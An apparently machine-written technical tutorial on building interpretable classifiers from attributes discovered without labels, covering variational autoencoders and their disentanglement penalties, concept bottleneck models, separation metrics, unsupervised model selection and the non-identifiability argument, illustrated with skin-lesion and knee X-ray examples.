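# Building classifiers on attributes discovered without labels: disentangled representations and concept bottlenecks

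## The goal and the parts of the method

Some image classifiers first score an image on a short list of properties, such as the size and colour of a skin lesion, and then compute a category from those scores alone. A person can therefore see from the scores which properties led to the answer. Normally people choose the properties in advance and label thousands of images with them. In another variant, a model learns the properties from unlabelled images, and people name them afterwards.

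Skin lesions make a good worked example because dermatologists already reason from such a list, a rule of thumb called the ABCD signs (asymmetry, border, colour and diameter). In *Tutorial*, a notebook for AIX360 (IBM's open-source toolkit for explaining models), the developers try to recover those signs from about 10,000 photographs without using any diagnoses. They train a network to compress each photograph into ten numbers and rebuild it from them. Then they vary one number at a time, holding the other nine fixed, and look at what changes in the rebuilt picture. One number appears to control the lesion's diameter, three its border, and one its asymmetry. The developers don't name the other five, and they match none of the ten to colour.

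Other teams found different attributes. Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, also used ten numbers per image and could recognise the lesion's size, its colour and the brightness of the surrounding skin. Sarhan, Eslami and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Disentangled Representations using Adversarial VAEs*, found size, elongation and skin colour.

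The next step is to fit a linear classifier that predicts the diagnosis from these numbers. This is the first step that uses the diagnoses. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. In an invented example, the weights for melanoma are 0.9 on diameter and 0.4 on raggedness of the border. A lesion that scores 2.0 on diameter and 1.0 on border then gets 1.8 points from its diameter and 0.4 from its border, so a doctor can see that most of the melanoma score came from diameter.

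Recognisable properties are not necessarily useful, though. Sarhan and colleagues trained a small neural network on the codes of a tenth of their images, and it classified 70.0% of the rest correctly, against 67.9% with codes from a more ordinary model. Harmless moles make up about two thirds of that dataset, so always predicting "mole" would score about 67%. Accuracy is a crude measure on data this lopsided, but both results are only slightly better than that baseline.

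### Terms

The network in the example is a *generative model*, meaning that it captures how the images in a collection vary well enough to produce new ones. Such a model represents each image as an internal code, and each number in that code is a *latent dimension*. A *factor of variation* is a property that varies in the data, such as the size of a lesion, whether or not any model has found it. The model's dimensions need not correspond to these factors. When each dimension changes with one factor and is unaffected by the others, the code is a *disentangled representation*.

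Sarhan and colleagues compared their modified variational autoencoder (VAE) with a plain one. A VAE is a standard generative model that compresses images to a noisy code and reconstructs them. In the plain VAE, the dimension that changed skin colour also changed the lesion's size and elongation. In the modified version, size and elongation barely changed when skin colour did.

An *attribute* is a latent dimension that somebody has named or could name. It can also be a *direction*, a fixed combination of several dimensions that move together. Papers mostly use "concept" both for attributes and for properties that people defined in advance. Turning a dimension into an attribute takes some human judgement even when the dimension is clean. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) used lesion dimensions to explain the outputs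 of a separate, fixed classifier. They had to pick out the meaningful dimensions and decide which end of each counted as "more", because increasing the value might make the lesion darker or lighter.

The *classifier head*, the last part of the system, turns attribute scores into a class. It is usually linear, as in the melanoma sum above.

### The concept bottleneck model

The method is based on earlier work with labelled attributes. Researchers built classifiers that used such attributes for faces and animals in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks, which predict the answer directly from pixels, soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) returned to the idea with modern networks and gave it its current name.

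A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the form $f(g(x))$. The first stage, $g$, maps an image $x$ to $k$ attribute scores. The head, $f$, predicts the class $y$ from those scores alone, which is why they are called a bottleneck. Each training example has an image, its attribute labels $c$ and its class. An existing network is easy to convert into a CBM by resizing one layer to $k$ units, one per attribute, and training those units to match the attribute labels.

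Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

- In *independent* training, $g$ learns to predict the attribute labels from images, and $f$ separately learns to predict the class from the true labels. The head first meets $g$'s imperfect scores at test time.
- In *sequential* training, $g$ learns as before, and $f$ then trains on $g$'s outputs. The head can therefore adapt to the mistakes $g$ tends to make.
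- In *joint* training, both stages learn at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error on the class, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error on attribute $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the attribute errors. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network with a narrow layer. As $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches that of sequential training. At intermediate values, $g$ can shift its estimate of an attribute towards whatever helps predict the class.

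They tested all three on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 X-ray observations and ten clinical attributes such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was distinguishing 200 bird species, using 11,788 photographs and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They also made a harder version of the bird task by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new scene. They gave each species its own kind of scene in training, then shuffled the pairings at test time.

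| Training | Knee grade (root-mean-square error) | Bird species (error) | Bird species, scenes shuffled (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not worsen predictions. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, with the joint model closest to the standard network. But joint training also has the most freedom to change what the attribute scores represent, so some of its advantage could come from leakage, meaning species information in the scores beyond what the attribute names cover. The joint model got 3.1% of bird attributes wrong, slightly fewer than the other two models, but this doesn't settle whether leakage contributed to its species accuracy.

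The bottleneck clearly does better on the shuffled scenes. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds in training, and the background is a poor cue for wing colour. Koh and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the choice of attributes. Their caution matters more when the attributes are discovered rather than chosen, because one of them could be the background itself.

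The other attraction is *intervention*, in which a person changes an attribute score by hand and observes how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted scores with the dataset's labels. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten attributes cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model improved the most, which makes sense because its head had been trained on true labels. A joint model with a very low $\lambda$ got slightly worse when corrected.

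The knee models used a three-layer neural network as the head. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a linear head, which is easier to read, accuracy before intervention stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

The bird interventions also helped, but the results somewhat overstate how well the method works. All birds of a species share one list of attribute labels, so a simulated expert who corrects enough attributes comes close to giving the head the species label.

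### What the labels cost, and what discovery changes

Koh and colleagues list the need for attribute labels as a drawback. In one of their two datasets, each bird photograph came with 312 yes-or-no judgements, about 3.7 million in all, and each judgement was made by a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds. Some workers saw a red belly where others saw a reddish-brown one. To reduce these inconsistencies, the team took a majority vote within each species and dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had, leaving 112 of the 312.

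Labeling the knee images required radiologists. The team discarded eight of the 18 clinical features because they were absent from at least 95% of the training images. For most of the features, radiologists had examined only patients with arthritis in at least one knee, so the team filled in zeros for everyone else. With these labels, the sequential model trained on about a quarter of the knee data matched a standard network trained on all of it.

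Even an expensive list can omit an attribute that the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that attribute lists are usually incomplete, because nobody knows in advance every attribute a future task will need. A classifier without an attribute for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles, however well it detects stripes and fur.

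*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods that avoid attribute labels into two families. In the first, a large pretrained model, often a language model, proposes the attributes. This takes little effort, but it only works for attributes that people can put into words and that the pretrained model has learned. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this a serious limit in specialised fields. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also objects that a list written without reference to the images can include attributes that don't vary in them, or that the image model can't tell apart.

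The other family looks for patterns in the data first and names them later. The lesion example belongs here, as does the method in *Concepts from Representations*. This method extracts candidate attributes from a pretrained image model and uses a second model to name each one from the images that score highest on it. A language model removes poor candidates, such as those that describe the background.

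Even when attributes are discovered without labels, the classifier head still needs class labels, and there is no guarantee that the attributes will be the ones practitioners care about. In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) summarise a more serious theoretical limit, which is that no method can disentangle factors from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions.

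Koh and colleagues also tested whether standard networks learn the known attributes without attribute labels. They trained linear classifiers to predict the attributes from the networks' internal activations. The error on bird attributes was 9.3%, against about 3% for the bottleneck models, and on knee attributes it was 0.68 against 0.53. They concluded that if you know which attributes practitioners use, you should train on them directly. The standard networks had been trained to predict classes, not to generate images, so the result doesn't apply directly to generative models. It is still a reason not to assume that familiar attributes can be found in any good network.

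### Three senses of "inspectable"

The case for these classifiers is that people can inspect them, which can mean at least three things. A person can read the head's arithmetic, each score measures what its name describes, or a person can use the scores and the head to predict what the classifier will do or to correct it. The first is true by construction if the head is simple, but the other two have to be tested empirically.

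The field has no agreed definition of interpretability. Marcinkevičs and Vogt report two properties that Zachary Lipton proposed: a person should be able to work through the model in a limited time, and its inputs and parameters should have an intuitive meaning. A linear head over five well-named attributes could have both. Larger heads quickly lose the first property, since a linear head from 112 attributes to 200 bird species has 22,400 weights.

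Some bottlenecks have nonlinear heads. Klein and colleagues put two hidden layers of 512 units on top of their ten dimensions, so they needed attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. For one harmless mole that their classifier labeled melanoma, the attributions pointed to skin brightness and lesion size as the main causes of the error. This was more informative than a heat map over the pixels, but it is an estimate rather than an exact account of how the head computed its output.

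The name a person gives a latent dimension can be wrong or incomplete. In another experiment, Klein and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that hue predicted the digit perfectly, and a single latent dimension encoded both. Someone who watched the colour change as they varied that dimension could reasonably call it "hue". That name would be correct but would leave out the digit, which the classifier was meant to predict. Klein and colleagues warn that a person may misread a dimension, and suggest checking each name against the image regions that drive the dimension.

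The problem remains when humans label the attributes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), by Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues, examines bottleneck models on the same knee and bird datasets that Koh and colleagues used. Espinosa Zarlenga summarises the finding as showing that a model can predict an attribute accurately while using parts of the image that don't show it. Alshami and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, which predicted both attributes and classes accurately even though their scores drew on the wrong image regions.

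Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe the strongest kind of test of a system's usefulness to people as one in which real experts do the real task with its help. Koh and colleagues did not run such a test. They suggest that a radiologist working with a bottleneck model might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would take more careful human studies.

Most work relies on a substitute measure that Espinosa Zarlenga calls intervenability, which is whether accuracy rises as one supplies more true attribute values. Even this is awkward to measure for discovered attributes, because no dataset records the true value of, say, a lesion's sixth latent dimension. A dermatologist who disagrees with a "border" score therefore has to guess what number should replace it.

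## Training an autoencoder so that each dimension carries one attribute

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. When compressing a photograph of a lesion into ten numbers, it could store diameter plus darkness in one number and diameter minus darkness in another, and it would rebuild the picture as well as if each property had its own number. It therefore needs an extra constraint to make its dimensions correspond to recognisable properties. Most attempts to add one start from the variational autoencoder (VAE).

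### What a VAE minimises

A VAE consists of two networks. For each image, the *encoder* outputs two numbers per latent dimension, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The code is a random draw around that mean, $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. The *decoder* rebuilds the image from this noisy code. Training adjusts both networks to minimise, on average over the images,

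$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;+\; \beta \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big).$$

The expression before the plus sign is the reconstruction error. The sum after it is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image is from a standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A plain VAE has $\beta = 1$.

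Suppose a dimension has $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ for some image, so its value is unusual and quite exact. The penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 0.01 - 1 + 4.61)$, or about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). A dimension with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image has no penalty, but its value is pure noise, so the decoder learns to ignore it. Raising $\beta$ to 4 raises the first dimension's penalty to 15.2 nats and leaves the second's at zero. If the first dimension lowers the reconstruction error by 6 nats, it reduces the total loss at $\beta = 1$ but increases it at $\beta = 4$, where training will make it noisier or switch it off.

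In a simplified case one can work out which of the two happens. Let the decoder be linear and let each dimension carry one factor. Call $S$ the variance that the factor causes in the image, in units of the pixel noise that the decoder assumes. The part of the average objective that depends on this dimension is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} S\sigma^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta \ln \sigma^2,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma^2 = \beta / S$, or at $\sigma^2 = 1$ if $\beta$ exceeds $S$. A factor with $S = 100$ survives an increase in $\beta$ from 1 to 4, but its noise level doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The decoder then receives a less exact value and produces a blurrier picture. A factor with $S = 3$ disappears.

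This is worrying for medical images because $S$ depends on how many pixels a factor changes and how strongly, which has little to do with the factor's diagnostic importance. A ragged border could matter a great deal to a dermatologist and still be one of the first factors that a large $\beta$ removes.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, measured the blurring on simple images of hearts, ovals and squares. The reconstruction error per pixel was 0.0017 for a plain VAE, 0.0032 at $\beta = 4$ and 0.0113 at $\beta = 60$. The model at $\beta = 60$ separated the factors best, but its pictures were hazy blobs. On photographs of celebrities, raising $\beta$ also made the codes less useful for classification. A linear classifier recognised wavy hair 70.2% of the time from the plain VAE's codes and 63.7% of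 the time at $\beta = 8$.

### Penalising dependence between dimensions

Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the version with $\beta$ above 1, called β-VAE, in 2017. It isn't obvious why a larger penalty should separate factors as well as remove them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed an explanation by splitting the average penalty into three parts:

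$$I(x; z) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \;+\; \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and $p$ is the standard normal. $I(x; z)$ is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the image. The middle term, the *total correlation*, is zero when the dimensions are independent. The final sum measures how far each dimension's distribution is from a standard normal.

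β-VAE puts extra weight on all three. According to Chen and colleagues, only the weight on total correlation produces the separation. The weight on $I(x; z)$ removes information about the image, which explains the blur. Three later methods therefore keep the ordinary VAE objective and add a narrower penalty:

| Method | Extra penalty | How training computes it |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | All three parts | Directly from $\mu$ and $\sigma$ |
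| FactorVAE | Total correlation | A second network learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones |
| β-TCVAE | Total correlation | A weighted estimate from each batch of images |
| DIP-VAE | Covariance between dimensions, and variances that differ from 1 | From the covariance matrix of each batch |

*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) introduced FactorVAE. Its shuffling step permutes each dimension of the codes separately across a batch of images, which destroys any dependence between dimensions. If the second network can't distinguish the shuffled codes from the real ones, the dimensions of the real codes were already nearly independent. Kim and Mnih point out that low total correlation isn't enough, because a code that doesn't depend on the image at all also has a total correlation of zero.

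One variant of DIP-VAE, Kumar and colleagues' own method, had almost the same reconstruction error as the plain VAE (0.0018) and recognised wavy hair slightly more often (71.5%). But it forces every dimension to stay active, and it tends to split one factor across several dimensions when the code has more dimensions than the data have factors.

All these penalties assume that the true factors are independent, but in real datasets they often aren't. Kumar and colleagues give the example of beards, which are rare on women. If wide lesions tend to have ragged borders, a model with perfectly independent dimensions can't have one dimension for width and another for raggedness.

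Independence may not be the main reason that VAEs separate factors. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) summarises an alternative explanation by Michal Rolínek and colleagues, which is that the encoder adds noise to each dimension separately, and this pushes the decoder to make small changes along different dimensions alter the image in orthogonal (roughly, non-overlapping) ways. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) goes further and defines factors by their orthogonal effects, so hair length and gender can count as separate factors even though they are correlated.

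### Discrete codes and diffusion models

Another constraint limits the values a dimension can take. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) gives each dimension its own list of ten learned values and rounds the encoder's output to the nearest one. It also applies unusually strong weight decay, which keeps the networks' weights small and so favours simple mappings. With few values per dimension, the model has to reuse them in many combinations, and the decoder can interpret these combinations most simply if each value always has the same meaning.

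Hsu and colleagues' model averaged 0.76 over four datasets on a 0-to-1 measure of how far each dimension tracks only one factor, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.58 for β-TCVAE. Without the weight decay, it fell to 0.63. They say they don't understand why the method works as well as it does. They also say it may suit the benchmarks too well, since the benchmark factors are discrete, like the codes. Lesion diameter is continuous, so the method may not capture it as well.

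Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 replaces the VAE's decoder with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the code. This largely solves the blur, because the decoder can produce a sharp image even from a short code. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a method that trains on composite images from a diffusion decoder. On *Shapes3D*, a standard test set of images showing a single object in a coloured room, the paper reports a separation score of 0.837, against 0.611 for FactorVAE and 0.613 for β-TCVAE. On MPI3D, a harder set of images of a robotic rig, the method scored 0.458, FactorVAE 0.240 and β-TCVAE 0.237.

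A powerful decoder can produce good pictures without a well-organised code. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained the same small diffusion autoencoder from 25 random seeds, each of which fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. All the runs ended with similar reconstruction quality but differed widely in separation. In some runs both improved gradually, while in others reconstruction became nearly perfect early and separation lagged well behind.

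Rasal and colleagues suspected that the decoder's skip connections, shortcuts that carry fine detail past the layers where the code enters, were hurting separation. Removing them improved separation but made reconstructions much worse. They eventually added gates that start almost closed and began training on a narrow range of noise levels. In a larger model, a combination of their changes raised the average separation score from 0.828 to 0.926 and cut its standard deviation across seeds from 0.099 to 0.043.

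*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns a velocity for moving noise towards an image. The basic training objective fixes only the total velocity, so two parts of the code could account for the same change. Chi and colleagues therefore divide the velocity among the parts and penalise overlap between their shares.

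A diffusion model can also serve as the encoder. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) argues that the usual Gaussian encoder is too rigid, since it can give overlapping codes to images that differ in meaning and can limit how well the decoder reconstructs them. A more flexible encoder would help with both problems, but not necessarily with giving each attribute its own dimension. It could even make that worse if Rolínek and colleagues are right that the attributes separate because each dimension has its own Gaussian noise, which the more flexible encoder gives up.

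### Scoring separation when the true factors are known

All these scores require data with known true factors, so in practice they are mostly computed on synthetic images. Shapes3D, for example, has 480,000 images covering every combination of floor hue, wall hue, object hue, scale, shape and orientation. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) describes the usual protocol, which trains models on the images alone, with ten seeds for each setting, and uses the factor labels only for scoring.

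Several scores start from a table of *normalised mutual information*, the share of the uncertainty about a factor that disappears once one knows a dimension's value. Here is an invented table for a three-dimensional lesion code:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Hsu and colleagues define *modularity* as the extent to which each dimension is informative about one factor only. With $n_s$ factors, $n_z$ dimensions and table entries $N_{ij}$ for factor $i$ and dimension $j$, their score is

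$$\text{InfoM} = \left(\frac{1}{n_z}\sum_{j} \frac{\max_i N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}} - \frac{1}{n_s}\right) \Big/ \left(1 - \frac{1}{n_s}\right).$$

Dimension 1's largest entry is 0.8 and its entries sum to 1.0, so its score is 0.8. The other two dimensions carry information only about colour, so each scores 1. The average is 0.933. Rescaling it so that the worst possible score is 0 gives $(0.933 - 0.5)/0.5$, or about 0.87.

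*Compactness* applies the same calculation to the rows and is high when each factor sits in a single dimension. In the example it is only about 0.60, because colour occupies two dimensions and part of a third. The *mutual information gap* (MIG) of Chen and colleagues also mainly measures compactness. It calculates how much more informative the best dimension for each factor is than the second best, then averages these gaps across factors. Here the gaps are 0.8 for size and 0.1 for colour, so the MIG is 0.45.

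So the same code can look good or mediocre depending on which score is used. Modularity seems more important for a readable classifier, because any single name for a dimension that mixes size with colour is misleading. Two dimensions that both track colour can share a name, although the head may split colour's weight between them arbitrarily, or even give them weights of opposite sign.

*Explicitness*, the remaining score in Hsu and colleagues' InfoMEC set, measures how well a linear model can predict each factor from all the dimensions together. On Shapes3D, a plain autoencoder scored 0.98 for explicitness but 0.41 for modularity. A person could make little sense of the individual dimensions of such a code, even though a linear head could predict the factors from it very well.

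The older and still widely used DCI framework also scores three properties, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which correspond roughly to modularity, compactness and explicitness. DCI fits a model, often a set of decision trees, to predict each factor from the whole code, and then uses each dimension's importance in that model in place of mutual information. Hsu and colleagues found the results very sensitive to settings such as tree depth.

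That sensitivity is one reason not to compare DCI scores across papers. For β-TCVAE on Shapes3D, the DCI disentanglement score is 0.46 in Hsu and colleagues' paper, 0.613 in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* and 0.741 in *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues, 2026). The papers also use different networks and training settings, so the trees may not account for all of the gap.

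Other problems affect the idea behind the scores:

- A score can miss an absent factor. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that ignores the orientation of shapes and still gets 100% on the metric that Higgins and colleagues had proposed.
- There may be several correct answers. Duan and colleagues note that hue and saturation describe colour as validly as amounts of red, green and blue do, but a score built on one scheme penalises a model that learns the other.
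- Related factors distort the result. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that when one factor helps to predict another, metrics confuse that relationship with a property of the code. It also finds that DCI and MIG need roughly 500 samples or more to be trustworthy.

Correlated attributes cause the same difficulty in work on concept bottlenecks. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) argue that disentanglement metrics are unsuitable for evaluating attribute scores, partly because they treat every dependence between attributes as a fault and miss small amounts of unrelated information hidden in a continuous score.

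### Choosing a model without labels

Hsu and colleagues tuned each method on each dataset and used the best-performing settings for their final runs. Someone with 10,000 unlabelled lesion photographs can't choose settings this way, because the true factors needed to score them aren't known. Reconstruction error can't replace that score, since Rasal and colleagues' runs had similar errors but very different codes.

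Duan and colleagues propose using agreement between seeds. Their method, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking* (UDR), relies on the idea that VAEs which separate the factors of a dataset will arrive at much the same dimensions, while those that mix the factors will mix them in different ways. It has four steps:

1. Train models with several settings, and several seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds.
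3. For each pair, compute the similarity $R(a,b)$ between every dimension $a$ of one model and every dimension $b$ of the other across the dataset, ignoring sign. Then score how close the table is to a one-to-one match.
4. Take the median score over a model's pairs.

In step 3, each row and column of the table contributes the square of its largest entry divided by the sum of its entries. Dimensions with a KL penalty of 0.01 or less are treated as inactive and excluded. Suppose two models have two active dimensions each and learned the same factors in a different order. The matching similarities might be 0.9 and the others 0.1, so each row and column contributes $0.81/1.0$ and the pair scores 0.81. If one model's dimensions are even mixtures of the other's, all four similarities are about 0.7, and the score falls to $0.49/1.4$, or 0.35.

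Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, many of them from a large earlier comparison by Francesco Locatello and colleagues. UDR's rankings correlated with those from four label-based metrics at 0.54 on average, or 0.60 when they also compared models across settings. The label-based metrics correlated with one another at 0.67, so UDR agrees with them almost as closely as they agree with each other. On one dataset, five comparisons per model were enough for a usable ranking. UDR rankings also correlated at 0.8 with the fairness of classifiers that use the codes.

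However, UDR can't find a single good model among bad ones, because no other model resembles the good one. It also tends to score models higher when they have learned fewer factors, since they often learn those few more cleanly. For lesions, this could mean choosing a model with clean dimensions for size and skin brightness but none for the border. A sensible precaution is to compare scores only between models with the same number of active dimensions, which UDR already counts.

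Agreement between runs doesn't show that the dimensions correspond to real factors. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency across runs and alignment with the true factors as separate properties, although it reports good results on both from a plain autoencoder followed by independent component analysis. UDR also depends on a theory about VAEs. Rasal and colleagues' diffusion runs fell into two groups, and if the runs with poor separation resemble one another, they could score well on agreement.

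### What failures look like in a traversal

After choosing a model, researchers usually check it with a *traversal*, varying one dimension at a time. The AIX360 developers found their diameter and border dimensions this way. Essalih and colleagues ran traversals on Shapes3D with a model that sorts its 15 dimensions into groups, and their results show most of the common failures.

Changing a collapsed dimension produces no visible change. One of Essalih and colleagues' groups consists entirely of dimensions that the decoder ignores. Collapse is harmless if the model has more dimensions than it needs. It is also easy to confirm, because a collapsed dimension has a KL penalty close to zero. It would be worth checking the penalties of the five lesion dimensions that the AIX360 developers left unnamed. If they are near zero, nothing is missing from the explanation. Otherwise, a classifier could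 be using information that nobody can describe.

Duplicated dimensions produce the same change, as in the Shapes3D model, where two dimensions both control the colour of the wall. Kumar and colleagues warn that moving only one of a correlated pair can produce unrealistic images, because the two values never differ in that way in real data. Odd-looking images at the ends of a traversal are therefore a reason to check whether two dimensions are correlated across the dataset. Essalih and colleagues count such sharing as a success, since their method looks for groups of dimensions that encode one factor together. The method gets the best DCI disentanglement score in their comparison (0.899), but its MIG of 0.452 is well below the best result of 0.616.

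The most serious failure for a classifier is a mixed dimension, which changes several attributes at once. One group in the same model still mixes the object's hue, its shape and the hue of the floor. Mixing can be hard to notice from a single starting image, because a dimension might change only the colour of a small lesion but both the colour and outline of a large one. It therefore helps to repeat the traversal from many images. Kim and Mnih consider traversals useful for spotting failures but too subjective and slow for comparing methods, because a fair comparison would also have to cover many seeds and stages of training.

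Traversals also can't show a factor that the model never encoded. In Kim and Mnih's β-VAE that ignored orientation, the three active dimensions cleanly controlled horizontal position, vertical position and scale. The fault shows up only in a comparison of the original images with their reconstructions, which don't preserve the shapes' orientation. The equivalent check for lesions is to encode some with ragged borders and see whether the reconstructed borders are smooth.

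## What unlabelled data can and cannot determine

More unlabelled photographs don't help to choose between a code that gives each attribute its own dimension and one that mixes the attributes but fits the photographs equally well. That choice requires either assumptions about the attributes and the network or a little extra information about the images.

### The rotation argument

Suppose that lesions vary in only two ways, diameter ($z_1$) and raggedness of the border ($z_2$), and that the two are independent with standard normal distributions. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two new quantities:

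$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A lesion with a high $u_1$ is wide and ragged, and one with a high $u_2$ is wide and smooth. The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$, so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation doesn't change that distance, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent standard normals too. If one decoder turns $(z_1, z_2)$ into images, another can turn $(u_1, u_2)$ into the same images by rotating back first. Both models then produce the same images with the same probabilities. Yet $u_1$ has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with diameter and with raggedness.

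The problem also arises with distributions that aren't normal. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent factors $z$ with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ while every component of $f(z)$ depends on every factor. One such function stretches each factor until it is normal, rotates the result, and then undoes the stretching. Images alone can't determine whether $z$ or $f(z)$ produced them, so a method that uses only images and separates one set of factors will mix the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that even unlimited data would not help.

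A classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The invented melanoma score from earlier was 0.9 times diameter plus 0.4 times border. In the rotated code, the same score is about $0.92\,u_1 + 0.35\,u_2$, and the lesion that got 2.2 points still gets 2.2. But 1.95 of those points now come from "wide and ragged" and 0.25 from "wide and smooth", so a doctor can no longer see how much came from diameter.

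The theorem applies to arbitrary data and to methods that are not biased towards any particular code, but real images have structure and real networks are biased towards some codes. A VAE, for instance, adds noise to each dimension separately, so its objective can take different values for a code and its rotated version. Experiments are needed to show whether such biases lead to the right code.

### The experiment with 12,000 models

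Locatello and colleagues tested this on seven image datasets with known factors. On each dataset, they trained six VAE variants, including β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds per strength. This produced more than 12,000 models, all with ten latent dimensions and the same architecture, so differences on a given dataset could come only from the objective, the penalty strength or the seed.

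The choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and the objective and its strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which has nothing to do with the images but mattered about as much as the objective. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

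Reconstruction error and the other label-free training measures were poor guides to the scores, so one could not reliably use them to pick out the good runs. Locatello and colleagues also tried reusing settings from a dataset with known factors. On a different dataset, these settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time when the metric stayed the same, and 54.9% of the time when it changed too. Even on the original dataset, with only the seed changed, the figure was 80.7%. Duan and colleagues later developed their agreement score to try to identify good runs without labels.

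Most of the penalties act on the noisy codes that the encoder samples, but people usually take the noise-free means as the representation. Stronger penalties generally made the sampled dimensions less correlated but the means more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means directly. Correlated inputs make the weights of a linear head harder to interpret, so the correlations between the means are worth checking before fitting one.

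The study also examined the common claim that well-separated codes let a classifier learn from fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each code, and divided their accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably have higher ratios. Locatello and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because few of their models separated the factors well. They also didn't test interpretability, the main reason to want separated codes for a readable classifier.

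### Non-Gaussian factors

The simple rotation works because a normal distribution looks the same from every angle. Suppose instead that diameter and raggedness are uniform between −1 and 1, so that the lesions fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where a lesion with the largest possible $u_1$ must have $u_2 = 0$. The rotated dimensions are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this difference to recover factors from a linear mixture, up to their order, sign and scale, if the factors are independent and at most one is normal.

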